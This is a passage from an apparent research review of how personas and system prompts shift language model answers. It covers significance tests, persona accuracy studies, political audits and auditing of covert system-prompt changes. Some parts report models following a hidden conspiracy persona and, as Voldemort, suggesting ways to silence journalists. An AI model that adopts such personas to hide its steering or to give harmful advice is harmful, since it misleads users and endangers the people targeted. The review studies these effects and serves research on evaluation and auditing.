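2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a vector meant to represent its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity between pairs. One set of similarities comes from pairs within the original answers, and the other from pairs with one answer from each prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, that makes 190 pairs within and 400 across.
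3. Compute the JSD between the two sets of similarities. This is the effect size, ω.
4. Pool the 2*k* answers, split them at random into two new groups, and recompute ω. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of splits in which ω is at least as large as the real one, with one added to both counts so that it can never be zero.

The last step is necessary because two finite sets of similarities never match perfectly, so ω is above zero even when a prompt has no effect. If the prompt makes no difference, the real split is equivalent to a random one. The test shuffles answers rather than similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent.

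A p-value above the threshold means only that the test detected no shift in these similarity scores. Rauba and colleagues state that the full distributions may still differ. The method also assumes that embeddings preserve meaning, but an embedding can reflect tone as well, so a strong dialect could push the p-value below the threshold even if the advice stayed the same.

In their first case study, on personas, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an opening instruction such as "Act as a doctor". Four of the roles were medical (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor), and they expected these not to change the answers. The others were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for NeurIPS, an AI conference. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Among the other roles, the comedian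 and the reviewer had a significant effect on GPT-4, and the robot, the child and the reviewer had one on GPT-3.5.

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models show no such pattern and are less robust, but their table is more mixed. Llama-3.1-8B matched the expectation as well as GPT-3.5 did, with significant effects for three roles, none of them medical. Gemma-2-9B showed the reverse, with significant effects for three medical roles and no others. No role had a significant effect on Phi-3-mini. The table covers 72 comparisons at an unadjusted significance threshold of 0.05, which would give three or four false positives on average if no role had any effect.

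The main results for GPT-3.5 use one OpenAI embedding model. In the appendix, all eight roles became significant, including every medical one, with any of three other embedding models. Replacing JSD with energy distance also made all eight significant. With longer prompts, fewer roles were significant, and none were at 800 or 900 tokens. The finding that acting as a doctor does not change the answers therefore depends on the test setup as much as on the language model. The effect sizes were somewhat more stable. With one of the alternative embeddings, ω was 0.07 for the doctor and 0.48 for the child, although the robot from the future, at 0.04, scored below the doctor. None of these figures measures whether the child persona gave different medical advice or the same advice in simpler words.

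### Ranking tokens: an older method and its revision

An older approach measures the change at each token position. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* to study alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. They had the tuned model write an answer by greedy decoding, then looked up each token's rank in the base model's next-token distribution for the same preceding text. They called a position unshifted if the token also ranked first in the base model, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

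Across 1,000 examples with Llama 2, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, and 92.2 percent were unshifted or marginal. In three pairs of models, only 5 to 7 percent of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly what Lin and colleagues called stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank". The models differed most early in the answer. In an example about a dog breed, the key word "Chihuahua" was at an unshifted position. Lin and colleagues took these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training and that tuning mainly teaches it a format.

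The same method could compare one model under two system prompts, but it would miss any change that leaves the top token in place, such as the rise in "Yes" from 0.10 to 0.30 in the mushroom example. Lin and colleagues also counted "cannot" and the beginnings of apologies as stylistic tokens, even though a model that starts with "I cannot" is often about to refuse, which changes the substance of its answer.

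Later work also found that few tokens change, but it undermined the inference that the change must be superficial. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a small tuned model insert words wherever a large base model was uncertain, which affected about 10 percent of tokens. In one example, Llama-2-70b alone got a subtraction problem wrong. After the small model supplied "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", Llama-2-70b worked through the steps and got it right. On a task of joining the last letters of words, the base model scored 6.7 percent, the small model 4.7 percent, and the two together 86 percent.

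Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of alignment directly. They retrained only the base model's final matrix to imitate the tuned model. This eliminated toxic and unsafe responses in their tests, and on average recovered 58 percent of the gain from tuning in math and 78 percent in truthfulness. In one problem about the price of pastries, the tuned model's answer contained 15 shifted tokens, most of them matters of phrasing. One was a digit, a 6 instead of an 8, which changed the total from the retrained model's $894 to the correct $694. A count of shifted tokens gives that digit the same weight as "To" or "There". Chen and colleagues' definition of superficial knowledge has a problem too, because retraining the final matrix plainly changed content if it closed more than half the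 gap in math accuracy.

*Sparse but Critical* provides the most direct evidence that a few tokens can account for most of an effect. It compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning by measuring the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) at each position of the same text. With one training method, more than 98 percent of positions had almost no divergence. The researchers then had the base model solve problems from AIME 2024, a math competition, and replaced its token with one from the trained model only where the two models diverged strongly. Replacing fewer than 4 percent of tokens raised accuracy from 8 percent to over 25 percent, the trained model's level. Replacing about 5 percent of the trained model's tokens with the base model's removed the whole gain. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

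The amount of change also depends on the type of training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found smaller shifts, in both KL and token rank, after reinforcement learning than after supervised tuning on examples. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reused Lin and colleagues' categories and found the same contrast. After supervised tuning, 78.9 percent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 percent were shifted, close to the 2023 figures. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of alignment is stylistic but argues that reasoning ability may not be. Part of the dispute comes from the hypothesis itself, which never had a precise definition, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). That paper restates the hypothesis as a claim about how short a program can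 adapt a pre-trained model to a task, and finds that 151 kilobytes can be enough for strong performance. On that definition, a superficial change can still turn wrong answers into right ones.

These studies compare models before and after training, not under different prompts, but they show that content and wording are properties of a whole answer and not of its individual tokens. Even if a persona directly changes only the opening phrase of an answer, that change may alter the conclusion.

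### Monitoring deployed models

Outsiders sometimes need to know whether an operator has changed a system prompt they cannot read. Chauvin and colleagues count three Grok incidents in 2025 that involved a modified system prompt.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested whether an auditor could detect such a change from answers alone. They used Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues had designed to show whether someone was using a stolen prompt. The auditor asks the model the same open-ended questions at two times, embeds the answers, averages the embeddings from each time, and computes the cosine similarity between the averages. A permutation test then shuffles the answers between the two times, separately for each question, so that differences between questions are not mistaken for differences between prompts.

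Kröger and Barkett simulated the change by adding a persona to a neutral prompt. In one experiment, the persona believed in a particular religion. In another, it believed in a conspiracy theory, and the prompt told the model to let this belief shape its answers without mentioning it. The questions in that experiment were about politics in general. They also modified Grok 4's long published prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview. Some comparisons left the prompt unchanged. The test's accuracy ranged from 95 to 100 percent across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Across all experiments, it missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged comparisons.

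This is good evidence that personas of this kind change the output distribution, even when the model has instructions to hide them, but weak evidence that they change the content of the answers. Kröger and Barkett point out that the test is sensitive enough to flag meaningless differences, and that in Levin and colleagues' work even typing errors in a system prompt could trigger it. They did not compare these personas with one that changes only style, such as a pirate, so an auditor who gets an alarm still has to read the answers to see whether their content changed.

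Chauvin and colleagues' method repeatedly sends the letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log-probabilities over time. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for a test based on sampled text. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, but the benchmark altered only model weights, so its accuracy figures do not apply to system prompts. Even if the method reliably detected a change, it would not show what had changed, because a one-token reply to "x" contains no advice to compare.

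Continuous monitoring makes a false alarm more likely because each test can produce one. An auditor who tests once a day at a threshold of 0.05 has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days, if the tests are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating monitoring as change-point detection. The data follow one distribution until some unknown time and another afterward, and the auditor needs a rule for when to raise the alarm.

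### Controls

A study of system prompts first needs repeated samples under a single prompt. Kaplan calls this a null test, and the difference between the samples should be zero within the margin of error. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time when asked again. A null test also shows how large a change the study could have missed. With 100 answers per prompt, about 80 percent of them "yes", the 95 percent margin on the difference is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes almost 500 answers per prompt.

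Each persona needs to be tested in several phrasings, because the wording of a prompt can affect the answers too. If "You are a physician" and "Answer as a doctor would" produce answers as different from each other as from those under a neutral prompt, the study has measured sensitivity to phrasing rather than the effect of the physician persona. The questions need paraphrases too. Kaplan wrote six versions of most questions and treated each set of six as one independent observation, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree and counting them separately would make the results look more certain than they are.

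To rule out effects of length, the neutral condition should include irrelevant text of the same length as the persona. A paragraph about the history of bridges could be the control for a paragraph about a forager. Li and colleagues used a smaller-scale version of this control, comparing the effect of a role label with the effect of changing one ordinary word.

Fixed answer options let researchers measure the content shift without embeddings or a judge. *AgentProv* (2026), which audits how models choose between tools, points out that with a finite set of options, enough samples will reveal any difference in how often the model picks each one. Statistical significance is therefore a poor measure of importance, because a large enough study will detect some effect from almost every prompt. Researchers should report the size of the shift for each type of question, because an average can hide it.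 In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven traits did not move, although two had clearly shifted.

It also helps to include a change that ought to alter the answers. Rauba and colleagues did this in a second case study by changing details of a fictional heart patient. Changing the patient's name should not affect the recommendations, but changing the cholesterol level enough to put the patient in another risk group should. A test that cannot distinguish these cases provides little evidence about the effect of a persona.

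Finally, a study should report whether the model reasoned before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan changed the training, not the prompt, but a persona's effect could also depend on whether reasoning is on.

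## Experiments on factual and reasoning questions

Questions with one right answer make it much easier to separate content from wording. If the answer is C, a model playing a pirate gets the same mark for choosing C as a neutral assistant does, however it phrases the answer, as long as the grader can find the letter. A real change in the score therefore means that some answers changed. However, a persona can also change many answers without changing the score.

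### What a zero average can hide

In an early large study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. The personas were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer"), and others assigned it to the person the model was addressing ("You are talking to a fireman"). A second version of each prompt began with "Imagine". The revised paper covers nine open models from four families: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

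None of the 162 personas significantly improved accuracy over a prompt containing only the question. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Two of the Qwen2.5 models showed no significant change with any persona. Matching the persona's field to the question, such as using a lawyer for a law question, raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues then tried choosing the best persona for each question. When they chose after seeing the results, accuracy rose well above the control. When they chose in advance, their methods, which included trained classifiers, did little better than picking a persona at random, and did worse with Qwen2.5. They concluded that the effect of a persona may be largely random. The high score with hindsight is weak evidence that any persona helps, because 162 random guesses at a four-option question would almost certainly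 include a correct one.

The average change in accuracy can be near zero even when many individual answers change. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions twice and gets 60 right the first time, with a neutral prompt.

| First run, then second run | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, then neutral again | 56 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 60 |
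| Neutral prompt, then persona A | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| Neutral prompt, then persona B | 48 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 52 |

Persona A leaves the score at 60, but 24 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That count excludes any switches from one wrong option to another among the 28 questions the model missed both times. Eight answers also flip in the null test in the first row, so only the excess over eight can be due to the persona. Answers can flip by chance because, if a model has a 50 percent chance of getting a question right under either prompt, two runs will disagree on it half the time.

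A drop can also be hard to confirm, as with persona B. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired answers, compares the 12 losses with the 4 gains and gives a p-value of about 0.08, so an eight-point drop on 100 questions is not quite significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024), a language model proposed a suitable job for each question, and the solver answered with and without that job as its persona. On AQuA, a set of math word problems, adding the persona changed 15.75 percent of the answers from wrong to right and 13.78 percent from right to wrong. The score rose by only two points, although almost 30 percent of the answers had changed. On a task about tracking a flipped coin, the persona corrected 4 percent of the answers and made 18 percent wrong.

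These counts have no null test, so some of the flips are probably noise. Kim and colleagues provide a partial check with GPT-4 on AQuA, where choosing between a neutral answer and a persona answer gave 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 70.9 percent for a vote among repeated neutral answers. The difference would make sense if the two prompts led to different mistakes, but the model that chose between the answers was also told to solve the problem itself first, which could account for part of the gain.

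### Experts, names and favorite colors

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) started from the premise that an expert persona should at least not reduce a model's performance, and that an irrelevant persona detail should not affect it. They tested nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total.

Expert personas improved accuracy or did not change it significantly in 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with an expert fitted to each question, such as "expert in ancient history". Accuracy rose significantly in 37 percent of tasks and fell significantly in none. Very narrow experts lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy in 22 percent of tasks and raised it in 11 percent.

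Irrelevant details about names or colors, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", significantly affected performance in 14 to 59 percent of tasks, depending on the model. The effect was usually negative, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

Those shares exaggerate how often an operator who picks one name would see a drop, because the measure takes the worst of twelve names or the worst of six colors. If each name had a 2.5 percent chance of a false drop, twelve independent names would produce at least one in about 26 percent of tasks. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoid this problem in a separate regression that estimates the average effect. They still find significant drops for irrelevant personas, so the effect is probably real.

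Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reached a more negative conclusion. They wrote eight expert personas and four behavioral ones, such as a critic and a safety monitor, and tested them on benchmarks including MMLU. The table gives accuracy in percent. The two R1 models had extra training on reasoning.

| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Average of the 12 personas | Expert matched to the subject |
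|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | not tested | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

Personas lowered accuracy in all five models, but the choice of persona hardly mattered. Using a persona reduced accuracy by between about one and 22 points, depending on the model, while the matched expert always scored within three points of the average persona. Longer persona descriptions lowered accuracy more. In one comparison, accuracy was 71.6 percent without a persona, 68.0 percent with the shortest description and 66.3 percent with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. On open-ended tasks, personas often helped. A judge model gave higher marks for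 writing and for extracting information, partly because the answers were more clearly structured.

In their results, Llama-3.1-8B's social science score fell from 77.3 percent to 21.8 percent with the matched expert persona, below the 25 percent or so expected from blind guessing on four options. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge should not do worse than guessing, so the persona may instead have disturbed how the model chose or wrote the answer letter.

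*Principled Personas* also makes it hard to believe that an expert persona by itself lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score by 22 points. It tested the same model, and no kind of expert persona significantly reduced any model's performance on more than 22 percent of tasks. Its expert prompts were single lines such as "You are an expert in math", whereas Hu and colleagues used much fuller descriptions. The two papers also used different questions, but prompt length and answer format seem more likely causes of the drop than expertise.

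### Demographic personas, then and now

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 datasets in subjects such as math, law, medicine and programming. They used three wordings for each persona and ran each wording three times. For comparison, they also ran the same wordings with "a human" in place of the persona.

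With the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 80 percent of the personas did significantly worse than the baseline persona, "a human", on at least one dataset. On average, a physically disabled persona and a religious one were more than 35 percent less accurate than the baseline. The drops often matched stereotypes. The religious persona's accuracy fell 69 percent on college chemistry but only 11 percent on high-school world history. The same model answered no when asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability. Telling it not to rely on stereotypes had little or no effect. GPT-4 Turbo did better, but 42 percent of personas still did worse than the baseline on at least one dataset.

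Newer models still change their answers under demographic personas, but there is much weaker evidence that the changes follow stereotypes. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B on multi-step tasks such as shopping online and querying a database. Racial and regional personas changed scores on the shopping and database tasks by about three points or less, but DeepSeek-V3's score in a card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the prompt said it was from Africa.

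Cao and colleagues attribute such changes to stereotypes that interfere with reasoning, but their table doesn't fit that explanation very well. In the card game, Qwen3 scored lowest as a white person, at 37.9 against a baseline of 61.7, and GPT-4o-mini's lowest score with a regional or racial persona was as someone from America. All six regional and racial personas lowered the score in both models. The baseline left out the two-message exchange that introduced the persona, so the exchange itself could have lowered the scores. A "human" persona like the one in Gupta's study would have helped to settle this. The table also gives single scores without margins of error.

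*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares ten personas with no persona on plain questions. It finds no significant change for Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-OSS 120B, while Llama 3.3 70B got worse. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 8.1 to 12.8 points under all ten personas. Because these gains were similar, the particular identity probably did not cause them. None of the models in these two papers is among the strongest of late 2026, so whether the strongest current models show the effect remains open.

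### Why accuracy drops

A persona might lower a score because the model imitates someone less able, gets distracted by the extra text, declines to answer, or answers in a form the grader can't use. Imitation would mean that the persona changed the answer itself, as the persona selection model predicts, while a grading failure would mean that only the form of the answer changed.

Imitation fits the GPT-3.5 results best. One of Gupta's three instructions comes close to requiring it: "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." The losses were larger where a stereotype would predict them, and making the disabled persona a disabled historian or lawyer for the relevant questions shrank the gap considerably. The extra text is an unlikely cause, since the persona "a human" in the same sentences scored no differently from no persona.

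More recent models often fail to imitate weakness even when asked to. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models reading tests that Norwegian pupils had taken. They told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and warned that the pupil might not always be correct. The pupils averaged 69 percent, while the models scored between 96 and 99 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 98.5 percent, was the least childlike. The models' few mistakes also bore little resemblance to the pupils' mistakes. The rank correlation for question difficulty was 0.85 between two groups of pupils, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.29 between the models and the pupils.

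That is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that a short prompt simply swaps in a less knowledgeable character. The models were given the passage and had to reply with only an answer in a fixed format, which leaves little room for a child's confusion to develop. Balog and Bakken also give no score without the persona, so readers can't tell whether it lowered the score by a point or two. Math may be similar, since *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) studies personas meant to do badly, and Hu and colleagues cite it as a case where simulation failed.

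Models still imitate their personas to some extent. In the regressions by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, each step up in the persona's education added 0.7 points on average. The five steps from an uneducated persona to a graduate therefore add 3.5 points, a small fraction of the difference one would expect between such people.

Distraction by extra text explains other results better. It would account for why matched and unmatched personas caused similar losses in Hu's table, and why longer descriptions did more harm. It doesn't explain why a persona improved Llama 3.1 8B on Igbo culture, or why Llama 3.1 8B lost more than four points on MMLU when Hu and colleagues emptied its system prompt. Perhaps each model does best with prompts that resemble those in its training. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that text about the user can also hurt performance on biomedical questions, even though such text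 gives the model no character to imitate.

Refusals made up 58 percent of the disabled persona's errors with GPT-3.5, often with an excuse about the disability, but less than 11 percent of errors for racial, gender and political personas. To exclude refusals, Gupta and colleagues compared each pair of personas only on questions that the model had answered under both. The gaps shrank where refusals had been common, but they did not disappear. On college math, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39 percent lower than the Obama supporter persona. This was the most extreme of many comparisons, and this part of the analysis used one wording and one run per persona.

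The last explanation, a changed answer format, may be the most underrated. Besides the below-chance social science score, a result in Kim's paper points to it. On a task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-4 scored 19.8 percent without a persona and 92.8 percent with one. A job title can't have taught GPT-4 to find the last letter of a word, so it more likely led the model to work through the steps or to write the result in a form that the grader accepted. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that personas lowered strict instruction-following in most models, as measured by automatic checks, even though overall task scores usually rose. A model that follows formatting rules less strictly will lose marks on some exams even if it knows just as much.

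An experiment that separates the four explanations has to include all of these comparisons on the same questions:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a less able character | An able and a less able persona in otherwise identical sentences | Only the less able persona lowers accuracy, mainly on questions that such a person would miss |
| Distraction by extra text | The persona and an irrelevant passage of the same length | Both lower accuracy by the same amount |
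| Refusal | All questions, then only those answered under both prompts | The drop disappears on the shared questions |
| Changed answer format | Automatic grading, then a human reading of the same replies | The drop disappears when a person does the grading |

Gupta's design comes closest, because it includes a "human" persona and treats refusals separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) controls for length well by replacing biographical facts about a persona with neutral facts, such as facts about Antarctica, in the same chat format and at the same length.

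The explanations can all be true at once, so the experiment should measure how much each one contributes. Suppose a persona lowers a model's score on 100 questions from 80 to 60. If 8 of the lost answers are refusals, 5 are correct answers that the grader missed, and irrelevant text of the same length lowers the score by 3 on its own, then only 4 can be attributed to imitation. Forcing the model to reply with a single letter would prevent most refusals and formatting errors, but it would also stop the model from reasoning in writing, which may be where a persona has much of its effect.

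## Experiments on opinions, values and refusals

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers usually offer fixed options, such as "agree" and "disagree", and count how often a model picks each one under different prompts. A reliable change in these counts is a content shift.

### Two audits that seem to disagree

In the main experiment of *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires, ten times each with an identical prompt. Of the 26 models, 25 scored in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. To measure the prompt's effect, the researchers gave seven models ten versions of the instruction that precedes each statement. The model's identity explained 90 to 98 percent of the variance in scores on the axes they report, and the version of the instruction explained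 less than 2 percent.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, covering four political directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, responded to 70 statements ten times under each persona and a neutral baseline, giving 63,700 answers. The prompt accounted for 88 percent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 percent on the axis from tradition to progress, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent on each.

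Both audits used the 8Values questionnaire at a temperature of 0.7, but their results differed. On the questionnaire's economic axis, the model's identity explained 98.1 percent of the variance in one audit and 2.5 percent in the other.

A variance share, written η², is a ratio of two sums of squares:

η² = (squared deviations of the factor's averages from the overall average, summed over all scores) / (squared deviations of the scores themselves, summed)

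Suppose two models take a test on which a higher score means further left. With one phrasing of the instruction they score 60 and 70, and with another they score 62 and 72. The overall average is 66, and the squared deviations sum to 36 + 16 + 16 + 36 = 104. The models' own averages are 61 and 71, each 5 points from the overall average, so the model accounts for 4 × 25 = 100 of the 104. The phrasing accounts for the other 4. Now replace the two phrasings with a left-wing and a right-wing persona:

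| What varies | Scores of model A | Scores of model B | Share due to the model | Share due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two phrasings of the instruction | 60 and 62 | 70 and 72 | 96% | 4% |
| Left-wing and right-wing persona | 85 and 15 | 95 and 25 | 2% | 98% |

Model B is 10 points to the left of model A in every comparison, and the choice of model accounts for 100 units of squared deviation in both rows. Its share falls from about 96% to 2% only because the personas raise the total from 104 to 5,000.

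The real audits differ in the same way. Two of the instructions that Sakhawat and colleagues compared were "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". Such a small change in wording should not change a model's politics. Bućan and colleagues used personas that specify the model's beliefs. They acknowledge that the prompt's share is large partly because they chose personas to span the political range. The two results are compatible, and neither percentage measures how much prompts matter in general.

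On the 8Values axis from authority (0) to liberty (100), the 26 models in the first audit had average scores between 45 and 72. In the second audit, the most extreme authoritarian persona lowered the average score of seven models from about 56 to about 6. That drop of about 50 points is nearly twice the 27-point range across the 26 models.

Studies with other designs found different shares of explained variance. Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, varied the model, persona, question framing, temperature and other settings together, using three questions from a 2024 survey of American voters. Question framing explained 16 percent of the variance on gun control and the model explained 6.5 percent, but the model explained the largest share on the other two questions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the system-prompt persona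 explained 21 to 25 percent of the variance in three of five models, and differences between questions left 58 to 66 percent unexplained. Bućan and colleagues scored whole questionnaires, which averages out much of the variation between questions, so their shares would look larger than these even if the personas had the same effect on each answer.

Milder framing has a smaller effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 33 models to answer as voters, then changed the verb in the instruction or removed the voter role. In both cases, agreement with the original answers was about 0.7 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For a model that supports and opposes proposals equally often, a kappa of 0.7 means the same answer to 85 percent of questions. The paper calls the positions essentially invariant, which seems overstated,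 although sampling noise could explain some of the changed answers. Asking for an answer "as an LLM" had the largest effect, mainly because several models then refused to take a position.

### Opinions the prompt did not mention

Asking a model about taxes after telling it "You believe taxation is theft" shows little. Asking about a topic the prompt doesn't mention is more informative, because if a prompt selects a character, as the persona selection model proposes, the model should also express that character's other opinions.

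Bućan and colleagues found some evidence that a persona can change a model's answers on topics the persona doesn't mention. In a follow-up, they wrote four personas that combined an economic position with a position on government and said nothing about social tradition. Depending on the model, scores on the tradition axis still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic axis. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved all seven models to the traditional side, while all seven stayed on the progressive side with the other three personas. When the researchers explicitly asked for an unusual combination, such as left-wing economics with traditional values, all seven models missed the target by more than they did with the usual combinations.

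The pattern roughly matches how opinions cluster among voters, but the questionnaire may create part of it. A single 8Values statement can count toward several axes, so an answer about government can also move the tradition score. The researchers say they would need a different questionnaire to separate the two effects.

Bućan and colleagues also found that a stronger persona does not always produce a stronger shift. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers when playing a revolutionary leftist than when playing the next milder left-wing persona. The researchers suggest that safety training may limit extreme answers, or that the models have reached the limit of what they learned. The lower scores could instead reflect accurate role-play, since a revolutionary might reject a modest reform that a social democrat would support.

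The most extreme right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. Nearly all the models started on the left and had further to move to reach the right-wing target, so the larger shift does not mean they are easier to push to the right. The left-wing persona brought them within 8 points of its target, while the right-wing persona left them 11 points short.

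Models also chose "neutral" less often under the personas. The rate fell from 38 percent at baseline to 2 percent under the revolutionary leftist persona. The baseline rate varied from 6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82 percent for Qwen3.6 Max Preview, so for some models, much of the shift was from "neutral" to an opinion. The format allowed only one label per statement, so a model might have hedged more in free text. When the researchers let DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse any statement, it refused only 5 of 420 under extreme personas.

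Prompt length doesn't explain these results, at least for DeepSeek-V3.1. A neutral 228-word persona, about as long as the extreme ones, moved the model's answers by 4 points, whereas the extreme personas moved them by 38 on average.

### When the system prompt did little

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, reached a more skeptical conclusion about system prompts. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and measured how much a model's answers differed between a left-wing and a right-wing prompt. In the first experiment, the system prompt contained a short instruction such as "Answer based on a left ideology". In the second, it also listed positions on nine topics, including immigration, gun control and climate change. In the third, the political framing was in the user's message instead of the system prompt, as four political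 questions with left-wing or right-wing answers already filled in.

The two kinds of system prompt had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1, but a marked effect on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 model. The filled-in examples had a clear effect, mostly on economic questions, and the effect grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the text's position. The system prompts described an ideology, while the user prompts demonstrated it with four examples in the exact format of the test. Putting those examples in the system prompt would have shown whether position or format mattered. Most of the models in these three experiments were also small (1 to 8 billion parameters) and ran in compressed form. The GPT-5 results fit the audit by Bućan and colleagues, who tested larger, newer models with longer personas.

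A further check casts doubt on whether the shifts were political. The researchers reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer. A model that had adopted a political position should have switched its answers. Most models instead shifted in the opposite political direction to the one expected, and by more than before. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models behaved consistently. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that models had seen similar questionnaires in training. A prompt that made "yes" more or less likely, whatever the question, would also produce a reversal. The researchers had mixed "yes" and "no" among the examples to prevent this, but the result still looks more like a change in answering habits than in politics.

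The size of the shift in the study also depended on how it was measured. Counting each model's more likely answer gave sizable shifts for the GPT-5 and Gemma models, but the average probability of "yes" moved much less. The two measures can differ because a rise in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes which answer is more likely but barely changes the average.

In a final experiment, the researchers mixed original and reversed questions and put nine examples in the user's message. The GPT-5 models' answers shifted in all six languages tested, but most other models' answers shifted little, and Llama 3.3 70B's hardly shifted in English. User prompts therefore did not reliably have a strong effect either. Models can also adapt to the politics of the person asking, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found this effect in every model it analyzed.

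### Four ways to be Voldemort

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separately scores how much a model talks like a villain and how much it helps as a villain would, each from 0 to 1. A questionnaire can't show whether a model that does the first will also do the second.

Their identity score, called persona-adoption depth, combines five measures, including how often the model introduces itself as the character, how rarely it admits to being an AI or playing a role, and whether it stays in character when asked to step out. The value-drift score combines six measures. Five cover refusals of harmful requests and answers to moral questions, both in single replies and after a longer conversation. The sixth measures whether the character claims knowledge it shouldn't have. For example, a model playing Voldemort might write a Python function and then claim unlimited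 knowledge of the language. GPT-4.1 judged all the replies.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort in four ways. The methods were putting 32 biographical examples in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on such facts, fine-tuning it so that the character appeared only with a special tag, and writing a two-sentence system prompt. All four versions identified themselves as Voldemort, but their answers differed when someone asked how a leader could silence critical journalists.

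| Method | Identity score | Value-drift score | Answer about the journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuning with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggests restrictive laws and criminal charges |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggests finding compromising material |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggests turning the public against them |
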